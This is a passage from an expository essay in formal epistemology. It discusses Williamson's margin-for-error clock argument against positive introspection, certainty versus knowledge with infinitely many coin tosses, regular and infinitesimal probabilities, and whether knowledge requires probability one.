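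A form of negative introspection fails in the same way. The argument does not count against KD45 as a logic for ordinary formulas, because no ordinary formula is equivalent to the claim that the agent is not certain of it. But it does mean that the concept of probability one does not include introspection in every language.

### A clock without numbers

The best-known case against introspection for knowledge is Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013). Williamson takes a person's evidence to be everything she knows, so the evidential probability of a claim is its probability conditional on what she knows, starting from some prior distribution. If there are finitely many worlds and the prior gives them equal probability, the evidential probability is the proportion of accessible worlds where the claim is true. It measures how well her evidence supports the claim, regardless of how confident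 she is in it.

Suppose a woman looks across a room at a dial with a blank face and a single hand. The hand can point to any of 60 equally spaced positions, which we number 0 to 59. Her eyesight lets her rule out only positions more than 10 steps from the real one. If the hand is at 30, the accessible positions are 20 to 40, and the strongest thing she knows about the hand's position is that it is one of these 21.

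She does not know that she knows this. If the hand were at 31, the accessible positions would be 21 to 41, and she would not know that it was in the band from 20 to 40. At 29 she would not know it either, because 19 would be accessible. She knows it only when the hand is at exactly 30, which is one of her 21 accessible positions, so the probability on her evidence that she knows it is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

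On her evidence, she is more likely to know broader claims. When the hand is at 30, she knows all four claims below, and each has evidential probability one.

| Claim: the hand is between | Positions at which she would know it | Probability that she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 30 only | 1/21 |
| 18 and 42 | 28 to 32 | 5/21 |
| 15 and 45 | 25 to 35 | 11/21 |
| 10 and 50 | 20 to 40 | 1 |

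She knows that she knows the last claim. For her to know that she knows that she knows a claim, it would have to be true at every position within 30 steps, which is the whole dial. But she can know a lot about her own ignorance. Wherever the hand is, the probability that she knows the first claim is at most 1/21. She therefore knows this, knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

Because no world has probability zero, an event in this model is known exactly when its evidential probability is one, even if the event is itself about knowledge. But a claim can have probability one while the claim that it has probability one has probability 1/21. The coin agent was correctly certain that she did not know, whereas the woman with the clock does know.

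The accessibility relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, since 40 is accessible from 30 and 50 is accessible from 40, but 50 is not accessible from 30. Miller's principle also fails, as it must in any model where the agent gives the actual world positive probability and lacks introspection. At 30, the band from 20 to 40 has probability one. Its probability falls by 1/21 with each step away from 30, so its average probability over her 21 accessible positions is 331/441, or about 0.75.

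The water tank example has the same structure with only three worlds. When the tank is empty, she knows that it is not full, but the probability that she knows this is 1/2. Williamson shows that copying worlds can make this probability any fraction between zero and one. If we replace the half-full world with 99 half-full worlds that differ only in some irrelevant detail, she still knows that the empty tank is not full, but the probability that she knows it drops to 1/100.

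### How much depends on the model?

Philosophers had argued against positive introspection before, with examples such as Colin Radford's unconfident examinee. He gives the right dates in a history test because he once learned them, but he has forgotten the lessons and thinks he is guessing. Someone who believes that knowledge requires accessible reasons can deny that he knows the dates. The clock example is meant to avoid this reply, since the woman sees the dial normally and is limited only by her eyesight.

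Raising the standard for knowledge makes the problem worse, because a stricter standard requires a wider margin for error. With a margin of 20 instead of 10, she knows only that the hand is in a band of 41 positions, and the probability that she knows this is 1/41. The problem disappears only when the band covers the whole dial, in which case she has learned nothing by looking.

Separating evidence from knowledge does not help much either. If her evidence rules out every position more than 5 steps away, while knowledge still requires a margin of 10, the probability that she knows the band is 1/11. Williamson extends the argument to rational belief, concluding that it can be rational to believe something even when one's evidence makes it almost certain that believing it is not rational.

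A more serious complication is that she may not know her own margin. Suppose the actual margin is 10, but margins of 9, 10 and 11 are all open to her and equally likely at each position. Then 63 worlds are accessible from the actual one. With a margin of 11 she never knows that the hand is between 20 and 40. With 10 she knows it only at 30, and with 9 she knows it at 29, 30 and 31. The probability that she knows it is therefore 4/63, or about 6 per cent.

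Williamson doubts that there is a principled way to choose such a model, so he argues for a weaker result that covers many of them. If, on the agent's evidence, the margin is as likely to be smaller than its actual value as larger, the probability that she knows the strongest claim about the hand is at most 1/2. This is because the probability is zero if the margin is larger, below 1/2 if it is the same, and at most one if it is smaller. Ignorance of the margin can therefore weaken the conclusion from "she almost certainly doesn't know" to "she is no more likely to know than not", but positive introspection fails either way.

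Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in 2011 that the example does not specify which proposition the woman knows, and that it seems to be "the hand is somewhere in there", where "there" refers to whatever she can see. Williamson replies that she can state what she knows without pointing, as in "the time is between 3:55 and 4:05". Conee and Feldman also assumed that positions she cannot tell apart look the same to her. Williamson answers that they may look different in ways she cannot detect. The assumption is hard to defend in any case, because she can never tell neighbouring positions apart, so it would make every position on the dial look the same as every other.

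Logical omniscience is an idealization here too, but it does not produce the result. The woman reasons perfectly, and her uncertainty comes from the limits of her eyesight.

### Defending positive introspection

The argument does need the premise that a movement too small for her to notice can change what she knows. When the hand moves from 30 to 31, position 20 stops being accessible and 41 becomes accessible. Defenders of positive introspection have resisted this premise. In 2013, Jeremy Goodman proposed models of inexact knowledge that do not produce improbable knowing. Daniel Greco in 2014 and Robert Stalnaker in 2015 defended introspection by treating knowledge as information that a person carries under normal conditions, much as a gauge does.

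To apply the gauge idea to the clock, suppose that the woman gets a reading from the dial and that, under normal conditions, the hand is within 10 steps of that reading. If her reading is 30, she knows that the hand is between 20 and 40, wherever in that band it is. Her knowledge now depends only on the reading, so the accessible worlds are those with the same reading, and accessibility partitions the worlds. She knows that she knows the band, and the probability that she knows it is one.

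This has two costs. If the hand is at 40 and her reading is 30, she knows that it is no further than 40, although a slightly abnormal look with the hand at 41 could have given her the same reading and made her wrong. Anyone who thinks that knowledge needs protection against such near misses will say that she doesn't know it. The model also assumes that she can tell a reading of 30 from one of 31. If she cannot, Williamson can run his argument again with readings in place of positions. I think

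 it was 30, she might say of her reading, but it may have been 31.

Kevin Dorst argued for positive introspection in 2019 from the way people talk. If the principle fails, an agent can know p while leaving it open whether she knows it. In the clock model, the hand is between 20 and 40 at all 21 accessible positions, including the 20 at which she does not know that it is. She therefore seems entitled to say, "If I don't know that it's between 20 and 40, it's between 20 and 40", but nobody talks like that. Someone who accepts introspection can explain this simply by saying that a person who knows p has already ruled out not knowing it. Opponents can reply that flatly asserting something presents the speaker as knowing it, which clashes with the "if" clause. Dorst considers a range of replies on their behalf and finds them inadequate.

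Williamson can explain some intuitions that seem to count against his view. We hesitate to say that a person knows something when it is almost certain on her evidence that she does not know it. He thinks this hesitation makes some sceptical arguments look stronger than they are. It may also mislead us into thinking that people can know several premises, competently deduce a conclusion from them, and still fail to know the conclusion.

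Weng Kin San showed in 2023 that two weakened introspection principles together imply full positive and negative introspection. The first is that if an agent knows something, she *could* know that she knows it, even if she doesn't now. The second is that if she does not know something, she could know that she doesn't. The weakened principles are therefore no safer than the originals.

None of this affects the standard definition of knowledge for multi-agent systems, on which an agent's knowledge depends only on her local state and positive introspection always holds. The clock argument concerns what a person with limited eyesight knows in a sense closer to the everyday one. The disagreement over margins for error remains open for that sense of knowledge.

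## Why does probability one fall short of knowledge when possibilities are infinite?

In the clock model no world had probability zero, and in the coin model the edge had probability zero only because we chose that value. With infinitely many possibilities, we may have to give some of them probability zero, because there can be too many for each to have a positive probability.

### Indira's coin

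Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Indira, who knows that someone will make an infinite sequence of independent tosses of a fair coin. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ. An endless run of heads is no more likely than that for any n, so its real-valued probability is zero, and the probability of tails at least once is one. Indira knows this and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether tails will come up. As it happens, the coin lands heads every time.

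Williamson argues that she has made no mistake, because she believed that the chance of tails was one, and that was true. If believing this had amounted to believing that tails would come up, she would have been wrong. In our terms, she is certain of "tails at least once" but neither knows it nor believes it outright. She reasons from the premise "the chance of tails is one", which is logically weaker than "tails will come up" because it does not exclude an endless run of heads.

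Indira's bets may not reveal a real state of mind, so Williamson adds that credences may be genuine psychological states and that Indira matches hers to the chances she knows, which makes her credence in tails one. Even so, giving an outcome credence zero is not the same as ruling it out. Every particular sequence of heads and tails has chance zero, for the same reason as the endless run of heads. If Indira ruled out whatever had credence zero, she would rule out every sequence, although she knows that one of them will occur. She must therefore treat some possibilities with credence zero as live, and to avoid favouring some sequences over others she treats them all as live.

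The argument depends largely on the demand for equal treatment. Suppose Indira cares only about when tails first comes up. Her worlds are "toss 1", "toss 2" and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and so on, plus "never", with probability zero. In this model she could rule out "never" and still have plenty of worlds left, just as we could leave the edge out of the coin model. Williamson objects that "never" is the all-heads sequence, which is no less likely than whichever sequence actually occurs.

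John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that in ordinary English, thinking something likely is enough to count as believing it. By that standard, Indira believes that tails will come up, whatever Williamson stipulates. He replies that her state of mind makes sense as he describes it. The dispute is about the word "believe" and does not affect the comparison between certainty and knowledge. Indira does not know that tails will come up, because an endless run of heads is compatible with all her information.

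### Why no set of worlds represents her certainties

With countably many worlds, an agent is certain of φ exactly when φ is true throughout the support. Indira has no support in this sense, because no single sequence has positive probability. Because of a difference between certainty and knowledge, no other set of worlds can determine what she is certain of in the way that the accessible worlds determine what an agent knows.

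If an agent knows every event in a collection of any size, she also knows their intersection, the set of worlds they have in common, because every world accessible to her lies in all of those events. If she is certain of each event in a list E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, she is also certain of their intersection. A world outside the intersection lies outside at least one event on the list, and the worlds outside each event have total probability zero. Probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that a countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero, so the intersection has probability one.

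This argument works only for countable collections and cannot be extended to all uncountable ones. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of heads and tails, so no list contains them all. Given any list, we can build a missing sequence by making its nth toss differ from the nth toss of the nth sequence. Each sequence has probability zero, yet together they have probability one.

For any sequence x, let "not x" be the event that contains every sequence except x. Indira is certain of every such event. Suppose some set A of worlds represented her certainties, so that she was certain of an event exactly when A was a subset of it. Then A would be a subset of "not x" for every x, so A would be empty. But the empty set is a subset of every event, including a contradiction, and Indira is not certain of a contradiction. So no set of worlds represents her certainties.

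Mathematicians usually present the same example as a choice of a real number between 0 and 1 under the uniform distribution, where the probability of an interval is its length and each single number has probability zero. If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a sequence of tosses becomes the binary digits of a number. The sequences that share their first n tosses fill an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, which is also their probability. A distribution like this, in which no single point has positive probability, is called atomless.

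If every single world has a probability, then "not x" has probability one exactly when world x has probability zero. The worlds common to all events of probability one are therefore those with positive probability. Only this set can represent the agent's certainties, and it does so if and only if the probabilities of its worlds add up to one.

| What the agent is uncertain about | Worlds with positive probability | Their total probability | Does a set of worlds represent her certainties? |
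|---|---|---|---|
| a roll of a fair die | all six | 1 | yes |
| when tails first comes up | every world except "never" | 1 | yes |
| a number chosen uniformly from [0, 1] | none | 0 | no |
| a fair toss: heads gives the number 0, tails a uniform choice from [0, 1] | only 0 | 1/2 | no |

In the last row, the set {0} would make the agent certain that the number is 0, which has only an even chance.

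### Halpern's support relation

In his 1989 report, Halpern sketched how to drop the restriction to countably many worlds. Some sets of worlds in a larger space may not be assigned a probability, so he counted the agent as certain of φ if the worlds where φ is true include an event of probability one. He also redefined the support at s as the set of worlds that belong to every event with probability one at s. He left the details to the reader, remarking that the proofs go through with essentially no change.

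For a uniform distribution, however, this support is empty. Every formula, even a contradiction, is then true throughout the support, so certainty is no longer equivalent to truth throughout the support.

The theorem that KD45 is the logic of certainty for a single probability function still holds when there are infinitely many possibilities. Its soundness proof does not use the support, and completeness needs only finite models, which the class of models still includes.

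The results that fail when possibilities are infinite are those that match axioms to conditions on the support. In the example of the woman who judges the water tank by eye, we can split each level into uncountably many worlds that differ in some irrelevant detail, such as the exact temperature of the water, and spread the probability uniformly over them. No world then has positive probability for her, so the support relation contains no links and is trivially transitive. But axiom 4 still fails when the tank is empty, because she gives only probability 1/2 to being certain that it is not full.

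Requiring the support to be non-empty does not help. We can add one special world where the tank is empty and she is certain that she is in that world. At every other world, she gives the special world probability 1/2 and halves all her other probabilities. The support at every world is now just the special world, so the relation is transitive. At an old world where the tank is empty, she is still certain that it is not full, but she gives probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 to being certain of this.

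### Wrong about some event, almost never about a formula

We can avoid the empty support if we consider formulas instead of events. If a language has countably many basic claims and all its formulas are finite, it has only countably many formulas. Each formula an agent is certain of is true on an event of probability one, and because there are only countably many such events, their intersection also has probability one. She is certain of a formula exactly when it is true at every world in this intersection. So a set of worlds can represent her certainties about formulas even when no set can represent her certainties about all events.

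If she has the same probabilities at every world, the same counting argument shows that the worlds where she is certain of any false formula have probability zero. For each formula she is certain of, the worlds where it is false have probability zero, and so does the union of countably many such sets. Halpern's theorem for countably many worlds thus holds for any number of worlds.

For events the answer is the opposite. Whatever the actual sequence x is, Indira is certain of "not x", which is false. She can therefore work out in advance that she is certain of some false event. The two results are compatible because the language has too few formulas to describe every sequence. For all but countably many sequences x, no formula expresses "not x".

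How far Indira's certainties differ from her knowledge therefore depends on which claims about the tosses the language can express. Suppose its basic claims are "toss 1 lands heads", "toss 2 lands heads" and so on. Any formula built from these mentions only finitely many tosses. If some results of those tosses would make the formula false, those results have positive probability, and she is not certain of it. So she is certain only of formulas that are true of every sequence, and she knows those too. In this language K and Cert agree on every formula.

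The language cannot express "tails at least once", because that would take an infinitely long formula: toss 1 lands tails, or toss 2 does, and so on. If we add it as a new basic claim, Indira is certain of it but does not know it, and it is false at exactly one sequence.

### Positive probability for every possibility

One way to close the gap is to require every possibility to have a probability above zero, a condition called regularity. According to Bottazzi and Katz's *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), its early advocates included Rudolf Carnap, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony. With regular probabilities, Indira could not be certain of "tails at least once".

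Real-valued probabilities can't all be positive when there are uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities. At most n of them can have probability 1/n or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the possibilities with positive probability by taking those with probability at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on, adding finitely many at each step. Only countably many therefore have positive probability, and the rest have probability zero. This proof does not assume that the possibilities are equally likely. If they are, they can't have positive probability even when there are only countably many. As Bottazzi and Katz point out, if each has the same probability ε greater than zero, then n of them have probability nε, which exceeds one when n is large enough.

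A modeller can also shrink the space of possibilities, as Daniel Greco does in his account of knowledge. For a question about the first ten tosses of a coin, 1,024 worlds are enough, and each has positive probability. But this model leaves out the question of whether tails ever comes up.

The more ambitious proposal is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. In the mid-twentieth century, Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the real numbers to the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals and obey the same rules of arithmetic. If ε is infinitesimal, nε is less than one for every ordinary n, so the argument about equally likely outcomes no longer applies.

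Several constructions show that this is consistent. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg proved in 1969 that we can give every number in [0, 1] the same infinitesimal probability while keeping the probability of each ordinary set within an infinitesimal of its length. Howson (2019) notes in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* that this also covers Indira's sequences. Peter Loeb's 1975 construction replaces the endless series of tosses with η tosses, where η is an infinite whole number of the hyperreal system, and gives each sequence probability 1/2^η.

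*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) also gives all infinite sequences the same infinitesimal probability and notes that this helps with conditioning. Suppose Indira learns that the coin landed either heads every time or tails every time. Each possibility should now have probability 1/2, but if each sequence started with probability zero, the usual formula for conditional probability would divide zero by zero. With infinitesimals, the formula gives 1/2.

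Regular probabilities also remove the difference in closure. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) combines regularity with perfect additivity, which extends the addition rule from countable collections of disjoint events to collections of any size, given a suitable definition of infinite sums. Only the set of all sequences then has probability one. Indira's probability for "tails at least once" is 1 − ε, so she is not certain of it. She is certain of exactly what she knows about the tosses.

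### Williamson's shifted sequences

Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot preserve regularity, because an endless run of heads must have probability exactly zero. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin every second forever. H(1…) is the event that every toss lands heads, and H(2…) is the event that every toss after the first does.

1. H(1…) occurs when the first toss lands heads and H(2…) occurs. The tosses are independent, so pr(H(1…)) = 1/2 × pr(H(2…)).
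2. Both events are endless runs of heads with the same coin. We can match each toss in the first run with its successor in the second, and the runs differ only in that one starts a second later. They should therefore have the same probability: pr(H(1…)) = pr(H(2…)).
3. So pr(H(1…)) is half of itself, and the only such number is zero. This is as true of hyperreal numbers as of real ones.

To support step 2, Williamson adds a second coin exactly like the first. It is first tossed at the same time as the first coin's second toss, and H*(1…) is the event that all its tosses land heads. H*(1…) should be as probable as H(1…), since it makes no difference when the tossing starts. It should also be as probable as H(2…), since the two runs happen at the same time with identical coins. Hence H(1…) and H(2…) are equally probable.

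Regularity conflicts with step 2 even without step 1. H(2…) occurs whenever H(1…) does, and it also occurs if the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads. If this extra sequence has positive probability, H(2…) is more probable than H(1…). *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) casts doubt on step 1 by arguing that infinitely many flips cannot be both perfectly fair and perfectly independent if every set of outcomes has a chance. It cites a puzzle from David Builes. How likely is it that the first toss landed heads, given that only finitely many tosses did? If we answer "very unlikely", we give up independence, because the other tosses already determine whether the number of heads is finite. This is a good reason to be careful about applying intuitions from finite cases to infinite ones, but it doesn't help a defender of regularity, because the conflict with step 2 remains.

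### Are the two runs really alike?

Howson rejects step 2. In the space of all sequences of tosses, H(1…) contains one sequence and H(2…) contains two, and a set with one member can't be isomorphic to a set with two. A bet on H(2…) therefore wins in one more outcome than a bet on H(1…). Howson adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg, and Loeb, had in effect refuted Williamson long before he published, by constructing the probabilities he calls impossible.

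The point about sets is correct, but Williamson matches the tosses of one run with those of the other, and the two runs differ physically only in when they start. The constructions show that regular probabilities are consistent, but this does not settle whether they treat the two runs alike. Howson agrees that they do not, and that they must give H(2…) twice the probability of H(1…).

The second coin weakens the counting argument further. An outcome must now specify the results of both coins, and each of the three events leaves all the results of at least one coin open. Each event therefore contains uncountably many outcomes, so we can no longer compare one outcome with two. Some finer ways of measuring infinite sets still make H(2…) twice as large as H(1…), but then H*(1…) cannot be the same size as both, although all three events are endless runs of heads with a fair coin.

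Howson reports another diagnosis from Benci and colleagues, who think Williamson conflates two models, one that starts counting at the first toss and one that starts at the second. They also think an equality between probabilities in different models proves nothing about either model. Howson notes that the version with two coins already separates the two starting points. Williamson claims that a single accurate model of the whole set-up would give both runs the same probability.

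*Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) rejects the matching itself and calls the assumption behind it spurious. Bottazzi and Katz argue that the natural numbers are only one way to model a very large number of tosses. We could instead suppose that there are η tosses, for some infinite whole number η. The probability that they all land heads is then 1/2^η. Without the first toss, η − 1 remain, and the probability that they all land heads is 1/2^(η−1), twice as much. This is no more surprising than nine heads in a row being likelier than ten.

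Such a series has a last toss, however, whereas Indira's has none, and each of her tosses comes after only finitely many others. Bottazzi and Katz accept that Williamson's description does not fit their model. They may well be right that no physical process requires us to use the natural numbers, and Williamson himself calls an infinite series of tosses a very distant possibility. These are reasons to set his example aside, but they do not show that he misjudged it.

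Howson's last defence is that the loss of symmetry is tiny. In the standard theory of repeated independent trials, shifting the numbering of the trials never changes a probability. With infinitesimals, a shift changes probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts, which no experiment could detect. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, therefore holds that Williamson's argument still fails when restated in terms of these shifts. But if infinitesimal errors don't matter, we could give an endless run of heads probability zero, which is also wrong by no more than an infinitesimal, and we would not need the hyperreal numbers.

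Regularity and symmetry also conflict in other examples. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) considers a series of tosses that is infinite in both past and future. Regular probabilities can stay the same when we swap heads and tails at any chosen tosses, but not when we shift the whole series by one place. The paper counts this as an advantage of ordinary real-valued probabilities.

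### A spinner that stops anywhere on a circle

The next example needs only one spin of a fair spinner, a pointer that comes to rest at a random point on a circle. Choose an angle a that is an irrational fraction of a full turn, and let S contain the points at angles a, 2a, 3a and so on, which are all different. Rotating S by a gives the points at 2a, 3a, 4a and so on, which is S without its first point. If every point has positive probability, S is more probable than its rotated copy, although the two should be equally probable on a fair spinner.

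The difference in probability does not require one set to contain the other, though a defender of regularity might attribute it to that. Suppose we divide the circle into arcs so short that no arc contains both a point and the point the rotation takes it to. S is the union of its parts in these arcs, and the rotated copy is the union of the rotated parts. Since S and its copy differ in probability, at least one part must differ in probability from its own rotated copy. That part and its copy have the same shape but no points in common.

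Bottazzi and Katz answer that a fair spinner need not be symmetric under every rotation, and that we may give up some of this symmetry for regularity. Critics also object that infinitesimals are arbitrary, and Howson concedes that the exact infinitesimal in Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction depends on a rather arbitrary choice. Bottazzi and Katz reply that real-valued models are not unique either. Given the usual axioms of set theory, some sets of points have no length, and there are many ways to extend the probabilities to more of these sets while keeping every rotation symmetry. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but the conflict with symmetry remains, because all these real-valued extensions respect the rotations and no regular model does.

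Regularity can therefore be kept by giving up some symmetry, but it is hard to find a strong reason to do so. David Lewis gave the best-known one: "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens". Howson dismisses this as bluster and finds few good arguments for regularity, even though he is the most persistent critic of Williamson's argument. An endless run of heads is compatible with what Indira knows, whether its probability is zero or infinitesimal.

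### Learning in finite models

With finitely many worlds, we can always start from regular probabilities. Williamson observes that they do not stay regular when the agent learns by conditionalization, which replaces each probability with the probability conditional on what she has learned. Suppose she gives each face of a die probability 1/6 and then learns that the roll was even. Faces 2, 4 and 6 now have probability 1/3 each, and 1, 3 and 5 have probability zero. In general, learning something true at every world changes nothing, but learning anything else gives probability zero to the worlds where it is false, even if probabilities can be infinitesimal.

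Williamson concludes that possible events with probability zero are hard to avoid even in finite models. This is true of the original space of six worlds, but it does not by itself show that certainty differs from knowledge. If the agent now *knows* that the roll was even, then 1, 3 and 5 are no longer accessible. All the remaining accessible worlds have positive probability, so she is again certain of exactly what she knows.

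Probability one does not imply knowledge if she conditionalizes on something she does not know. Suppose a friend tells her that the roll was even, and she gives this probability one, although for all she knows he misread the die. Then 1, 3 and 5 have probability zero but are still accessible. She could have avoided this by giving a small probability to his being mistaken. Indira cannot avoid it this way with real-valued probabilities, because her outcomes have probability zero before she learns anything.

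## Does knowledge require probability one?

The coin agent and Indira are both certain of something they do not know. The entailment axiom, Kφ → Cert φ, concerns the opposite direction. It states that whatever an agent knows has probability one for her. The axiom is easy to satisfy in a model with countably many worlds, because it holds whenever every world with positive probability is accessible. It is much harder to defend as a claim about people. Most of us would say that we know what we had for breakfast and which city is the capital of France, but would also admit a tiny chance of being wrong about each.

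In *Knowledge and Certainty*, Stanley (2008) asks whether knowledge requires either subjective (psychological) certainty or epistemic certainty. He counts a claim as epistemically certain for a person if she knows it, or is in a position to know it, on evidence that gives her the highest degree of justification. The nearest probabilistic equivalent of subjective certainty is credence one, and that of epistemic certainty is evidential probability one. The entailment axiom therefore splits into two claims, that knowledge requires credence one and that it requires evidential probability one, and a philosopher can accept either without the other.

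Sceptics have appealed to both subjective and epistemic certainty. Peter Unger argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that knowledge requires subjective certainty, that we are hardly ever subjectively certain of anything, and that we therefore know next to nothing. Moon (2025), in *Certainty*, explains Unger's second premise by comparing "certain" with "flat". A surface is flat only if it has no bumps, so nothing can be flatter than a flat surface, and a microscope shows bumps on almost every surface. Likewise, someone is certain only if she has no doubt. If you are certain that there are cars, nobody can be more certain of anything, even of their own existence, than you are of that. The other sceptical argument starts from epistemic certainty. If this requires independent evidence that logically entails the claim, we have it for almost nothing outside our own minds, since we could have had all the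 same experiences in a vivid enough dream.

### "I know, but I'm not certain"

Unger linked knowledge to certainty by pointing to sentences such as "I know that it's raining, but I'm not certain that it is", which sounds like a contradiction. Philosophers use the same kind of evidence to show that knowledge requires truth. Stanley accepts that the sentence is odd, but finds that several further tests support a truth requirement and not a certainty requirement. The examples below follow his pattern.

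| Test | Truth | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the general claim trivial? | "Everything I know is true": yes | "I'm certain of everything I know": no |
| Is it wrong to say of someone else that she knows but lacks it? | "She knows the shop is shut, but it's open": plainly wrong | "She knows the shop is shut but, cautious as ever, she's only fairly certain": acceptable |
| Is it redundant to add it? | "I know he came. In fact, he came": yes | "I know he came. In fact, I'm certain he did": no |

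Stanley explains why Unger's sentence is odd by the rule that we should assert only what we are certain of. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" is just as odd, even though it does not contain the word "know". In both sentences the speaker asserts something and then denies that she was entitled to assert it.

One variant, "John knows that it's raining, though it isn't certain that it is," sounds odd even though it concerns somebody else's knowledge. Stanley holds that "it isn't certain" refers to the speaker's own evidence. If Hannah says this, the rule that speakers must be certain of what they assert requires her to be certain that John knows it is raining. Since people know only truths, she must also be certain that it is raining, but she goes on to deny that this is certain. The clash concerns Hannah's own certainty, so it does not show that John needs to be certain. *Certainty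 and Assertion* (Vollet 2020) defends a similar rule.

In English, "she knows for certain" is a stronger statement than "she knows", and Beddor shows in *New Work for Certainty* that the same is true in Italian, Romanian, Indonesian, Malayalam, Korean and Japanese. The extra words do more than repeat the idea for emphasis, since repetition alone does not make a statement stronger. "Likely and probable", for example, does not mean "very likely". Beddor models the difference with worlds. To know something, a person must rule out every world in some set where it is false, and to be certain of it she must do so for a larger set. A policeman who recognises a false identity card knows that the man in front of him is not the person named on it. He is not quite certain, because he cannot rule out the far-fetched possibility that the man forged a card in his own name to cause confusion.

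In Beddor's model, certainty implies knowledge, but Cert does not imply knowledge. The linguistic evidence therefore shows that knowledge does not require what English speakers call certainty, but it does not settle whether knowledge requires probability one. Stanley himself thinks that nobody knows a claim that, for all she knows, might be false. This agrees with the possible-worlds clause for K, under which Kφ is true only if φ is true at every accessible world.

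### A dollar against ten million

Probability one also has consequences for action. Suppose a bet pays 1 dollar if a claim is true and costs 10 million dollars if it is false, and assume for simplicity that every dollar is worth the same to the agent. If the agent's credence in the claim is p, the bet's expected value is p − 10,000,000 × (1 − p) dollars.

| Chance of being wrong, by her own credence | Expected value of the bet |
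|---|---|
| none (credence 1) | 1 dollar |
| one in 100 million | about 90 cents |
| one in a million (credence 0.999999) | about −9 dollars |
| one in 10,000 (credence 0.9999) | about −999 dollars |

The bet is worth taking only if she puts her chance of being wrong below about one in ten million. Only a credence of one makes such a bet worth taking however large the possible loss.

Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability*, gives an everyday example. Somebody asks him the time, and he looks at the corner of his computer screen and says without hesitation that it is 9:55. If the same person asks him to bet his life on it for the chance of winning a penny, he declines, because the clock may be a little slow or may not have changed for daylight saving. Four claims about him are each plausible, but they cannot all be true:

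- He knows that it is 9:55.
- Anyone who knows a claim has credence one in it.
- Anyone with credence one in a claim should take any bet on it that could bring a gain.
- He is right to refuse the bet.

Unger would deny that the person knows the time. Fallibilists, who allow knowledge without conclusive evidence, can deny that knowledge requires credence one. Greco thinks that the offer changes what the person believes, so the first claim is true before the offer and the last is true after it.

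Logical truths give us a reason to reject the link between credence and betting. The laws of probability give every logical truth probability one, so on the standard theory it is rational to stake anything on a logical truth. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the penalty were the torture of one's family, it would seem reasonable to refuse a bet even on "all bachelors are unmarried". If refusing that bet is compatible with probability one, perhaps refusing a bet on the time of day is too. The comparison only helps a little, however, because a person who hesitates over a logical truth may doubt her own reasoning. A perfect reasoner would have no such doubt but could still wonder whether the clock was slow.

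### Ten thousand tickets

Lotteries are a problem for the view that knowledge requires only a probability slightly below one. In Williamson's example, Lottie has one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and a single winner. The probability that her ticket will lose is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly, but she does not believe outright that it will lose. Her ticket wins. Like Indira, she has made no mistake, because she believed only that her chance of losing was 0.9999.

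She also does not seem to have known, before the draw, that an ordinary losing ticket would lose. The same problem arises for any proposal that a person knows a true claim if her credence in it is at least t, for some t below one. In a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, each ticket loses with a probability above t. If t is 0.999999, 1,000,001 tickets are enough. Everyone holding a losing ticket would then know beforehand that they were going to lose, which is no more plausible than it was for Lottie.

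The same proposal leads to inconsistency when applied to belief. Lottie could believe of each of the 10,000 tickets that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. This cannot happen if belief requires credence one, because if finitely many claims each have probability one, so does their conjunction.

Strictly speaking, the lottery shows only that no probability below one is sufficient for knowledge, whereas the entailment axiom concerns what is necessary for it. To test the axiom, we must compare Lottie with people who do know things. Suppose a woman reads the result of a football match in a reliable newspaper that misprints one result in a thousand. We would normally say that she knows the result. If her credence is 0.999, she is less confident of the result than Lottie is of losing. So either the reader's probability is higher than the misprint rate suggests, perhaps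 one, or something other than a low probability prevents Lottie from knowing. A fallibilist can reply that the newspaper would probably have printed a different result if the match had ended differently, whereas nothing Lottie has seen depends on which ticket wins.

Williamson explains the difference by what each person relies on. Lottie reasons from the premise that her chance of losing is 0.9999, and does not use "my ticket will lose" as a premise. Indira likewise reasons from the probability of "tails at least once", not from the proposition itself, although that probability is one. So even if knowledge required probability one, raising Lottie's probability of losing to one would not be enough to give her knowledge.

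### Probability one among the live possibilities

Greco defends the probability-one requirement for credences. His claim is about outright belief, which feels from the inside just like knowing, and not about the hedged attitude people express when they answer a question about the bank's opening hours with "yes, I believe so". If outright belief requires credence one, and knowledge requires outright belief, then knowledge requires credence one.

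Greco's argument starts from our limited powers of reasoning. Nobody can consider every logical possibility, and outright beliefs let us ignore most of them. But these beliefs often do not settle what to do. If rain and sunshine are both still open, someone who trusts a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain can use that number to decide whether to take an umbrella. On his picture, we spread credences only over the possibilities that our outright beliefs leave open. Every probability function assigns probability one to whatever is true in all the possibilities it covers, so whatever we believe outright has credence one.

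This explains several things that otherwise need separate explanations. Lottie should say "I'll very probably lose" rather than "I'll lose", because winning is still a live possibility for her. A person's outright beliefs should also be consistent, because no probability function gives probability one to each of several claims that contradict one another.

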